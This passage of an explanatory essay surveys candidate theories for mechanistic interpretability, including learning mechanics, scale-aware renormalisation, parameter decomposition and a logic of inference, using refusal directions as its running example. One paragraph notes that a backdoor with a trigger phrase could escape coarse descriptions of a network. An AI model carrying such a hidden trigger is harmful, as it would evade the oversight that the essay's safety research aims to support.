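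None of these laws indicates whether a direction represents refusal. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They hope it will help interpretability by giving "feature" a mathematical definition and showing when features should be sparse or correspond to directions. So far it has done neither for realistic networks.

### Changing the resolution

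Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to borrow renormalisation from physics. This is a family of methods for finding which small details affect large-scale behaviour.

A simple example is a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbouring magnets tend to line up, with a strength K that depends on the temperature. Suppose we ignore every second magnet. The remaining ones still tend to line up with their new neighbours, but with a strength K′ given by

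tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If K starts at 1, repeating the step gives 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. From far enough away, the magnets look independent. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks this way and relevant if it grows. The method depends on choosing a good way to discard detail. For magnets on a flat grid, ignoring every second one creates complicated interactions between distant magnets, which makes the description harder to use.

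For a neural network, the basic objects would be features at a chosen resolution. Greenspan and colleagues compare how SAE features split, such as "scientist" into "Einstein" and "Turing", to looking at a physical system in finer detail. In their view, splitting is not necessarily an error, but researchers need to know whether the SAE's levels of detail match the network's own.

The most valuable result would be a guaranteed limit on how much the details left out of a description can affect a network's behavior. SAEs don't come with such a guarantee. If researchers proved, for example, that no change in the omitted details could alter the probability of a refusal by more than one percentage point, an incomplete list of features would be safe to use for predicting refusals to within that margin.

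Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda but have no measured results from a language model yet. They don't know which scale is natural for a network, and they expect guarantees to hold first in toy models. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as a description becomes coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. A backdoor might be one. A coarse description could omit it because it has almost no effect on ordinary text, but it could still control the output when its trigger phrase appeared.

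### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Recovers existing successes? | Explains existing failures? | Predicts something new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | Partly, including a known circuit in GPT-2 | Feature splitting, in one small model | The effects of some edits to the weights |
| Sparse training | Not for existing large models | No | An input that confuses one of its circuits |
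| Learning mechanics | No | Not yet | The level at which sharpness settles |
| Scale-aware interpretability | Not yet | Suggests a reason for feature splitting | Not yet |

No candidate comes close to what matrix mechanics achieved. Learning mechanics has the most precise prediction, but that prediction concerns a quantity that no safety test uses. Parameter decomposition does best on the problems that interpretability researchers care about, though the evidence is mostly from small models. The candidates are compatible, and a successful theory might combine several.

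### The equations are already known

The theory that interpretability lacks is probably not a new fundamental law. Unlike Bohr's colleagues, who did not know the law that governs an electron in an atom, interpretability researchers already have the corresponding law for a network. A computer can calculate every activation from the weights and a prompt, and it can in principle repeat the whole of training from the data, the starting weights and the training procedure.

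Chemistry after 1925 may be a closer comparison. Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists knew all the laws needed for chemistry, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. Chemists kept using simpler ideas such as bonds between atoms, which they could now treat as approximations to quantum mechanics. Simon and colleagues hope for something similar for networks and compare it to the theory of gases, in which pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict how a gas expands without tracking every molecule.

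If interpretability needs this kind of simplification, more than one may be good, just as a street map and a world map can both be accurate. Researchers can also check a simplified description against the full network, whereas physicists in 1923 could check their orbits only against experiments.

But having the equations does not guarantee that a short description exists. One commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubts that language models are sparse enough for most of these methods, but would not be surprised if small models had complete and understandable explanations, because the world they model can probably be explained in sparse terms.

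A simplification can also remove what it was meant to help explain. Theorists often study infinitely wide networks because the mathematics is easier. In the first infinite-width limit they worked out for training, the activations inside the network hardly change, so the network never learns features. They then found another limit in which it does, by making the network's initial output shrink faster as the width grows. Both are legitimate limits of the same equations, but only the second is much use for studying features.

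Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and a kind of psychology studies a model's abilities, personality and goals. They compare the study of training to the study of evolution, because biologists often understand an organ by asking how it evolved. The comparison is sensible, but interpretability researchers don't have to wait for a theory of training, just as biologists learned a great deal about the heart before Darwin.

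Simon and colleagues also answer several criticisms of their programme:

- To the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that large models have only recently given theorists enough to measure. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a theory is near.
- To the complaint that their solvable networks are far simpler than language models, they reply that partial theories are already useful. The method for choosing learning rates supports them.
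- Some critics think we need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues say we need both. This seems right, because what a network learns about refusal must depend on the examples of refusal it has seen.
- Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts will remain involved. Their better argument is that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read, whoever discovers it.

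### Rules for drawing conclusions without a theory

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, proposed something more modest than a theory. They separate the conclusions that researchers often run together:

- Every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.
- The unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis.
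- A network may contain information without using it.
- A part may affect behaviour without doing the job that researchers think it does.
- Knowing what each part does is different from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
- Researchers should check what stays the same across training runs and models, and then reconsider their choice of unit.

Hu and colleagues draw much of this from mistakes in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but if scientists destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The temporary silencing had disturbed other regions, so its effect did not show what the silenced region normally does. Language models pose a related problem for experiments, because later parts of a model can partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one.

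The proposal does not identify the right unit or predict any measurement, so it can't replace the current methods. But researchers can use it now to see how far an experiment has got. For instance, Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed only that certain directions affect behaviour.

Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When scientists briefly silenced one half in an experiment, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Interpretability researchers could test refusal in the same way, by subtracting the refusal direction in one layer and checking whether later layers restore it. If they do, a model that still refuses after the subtraction may have been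 using the direction.
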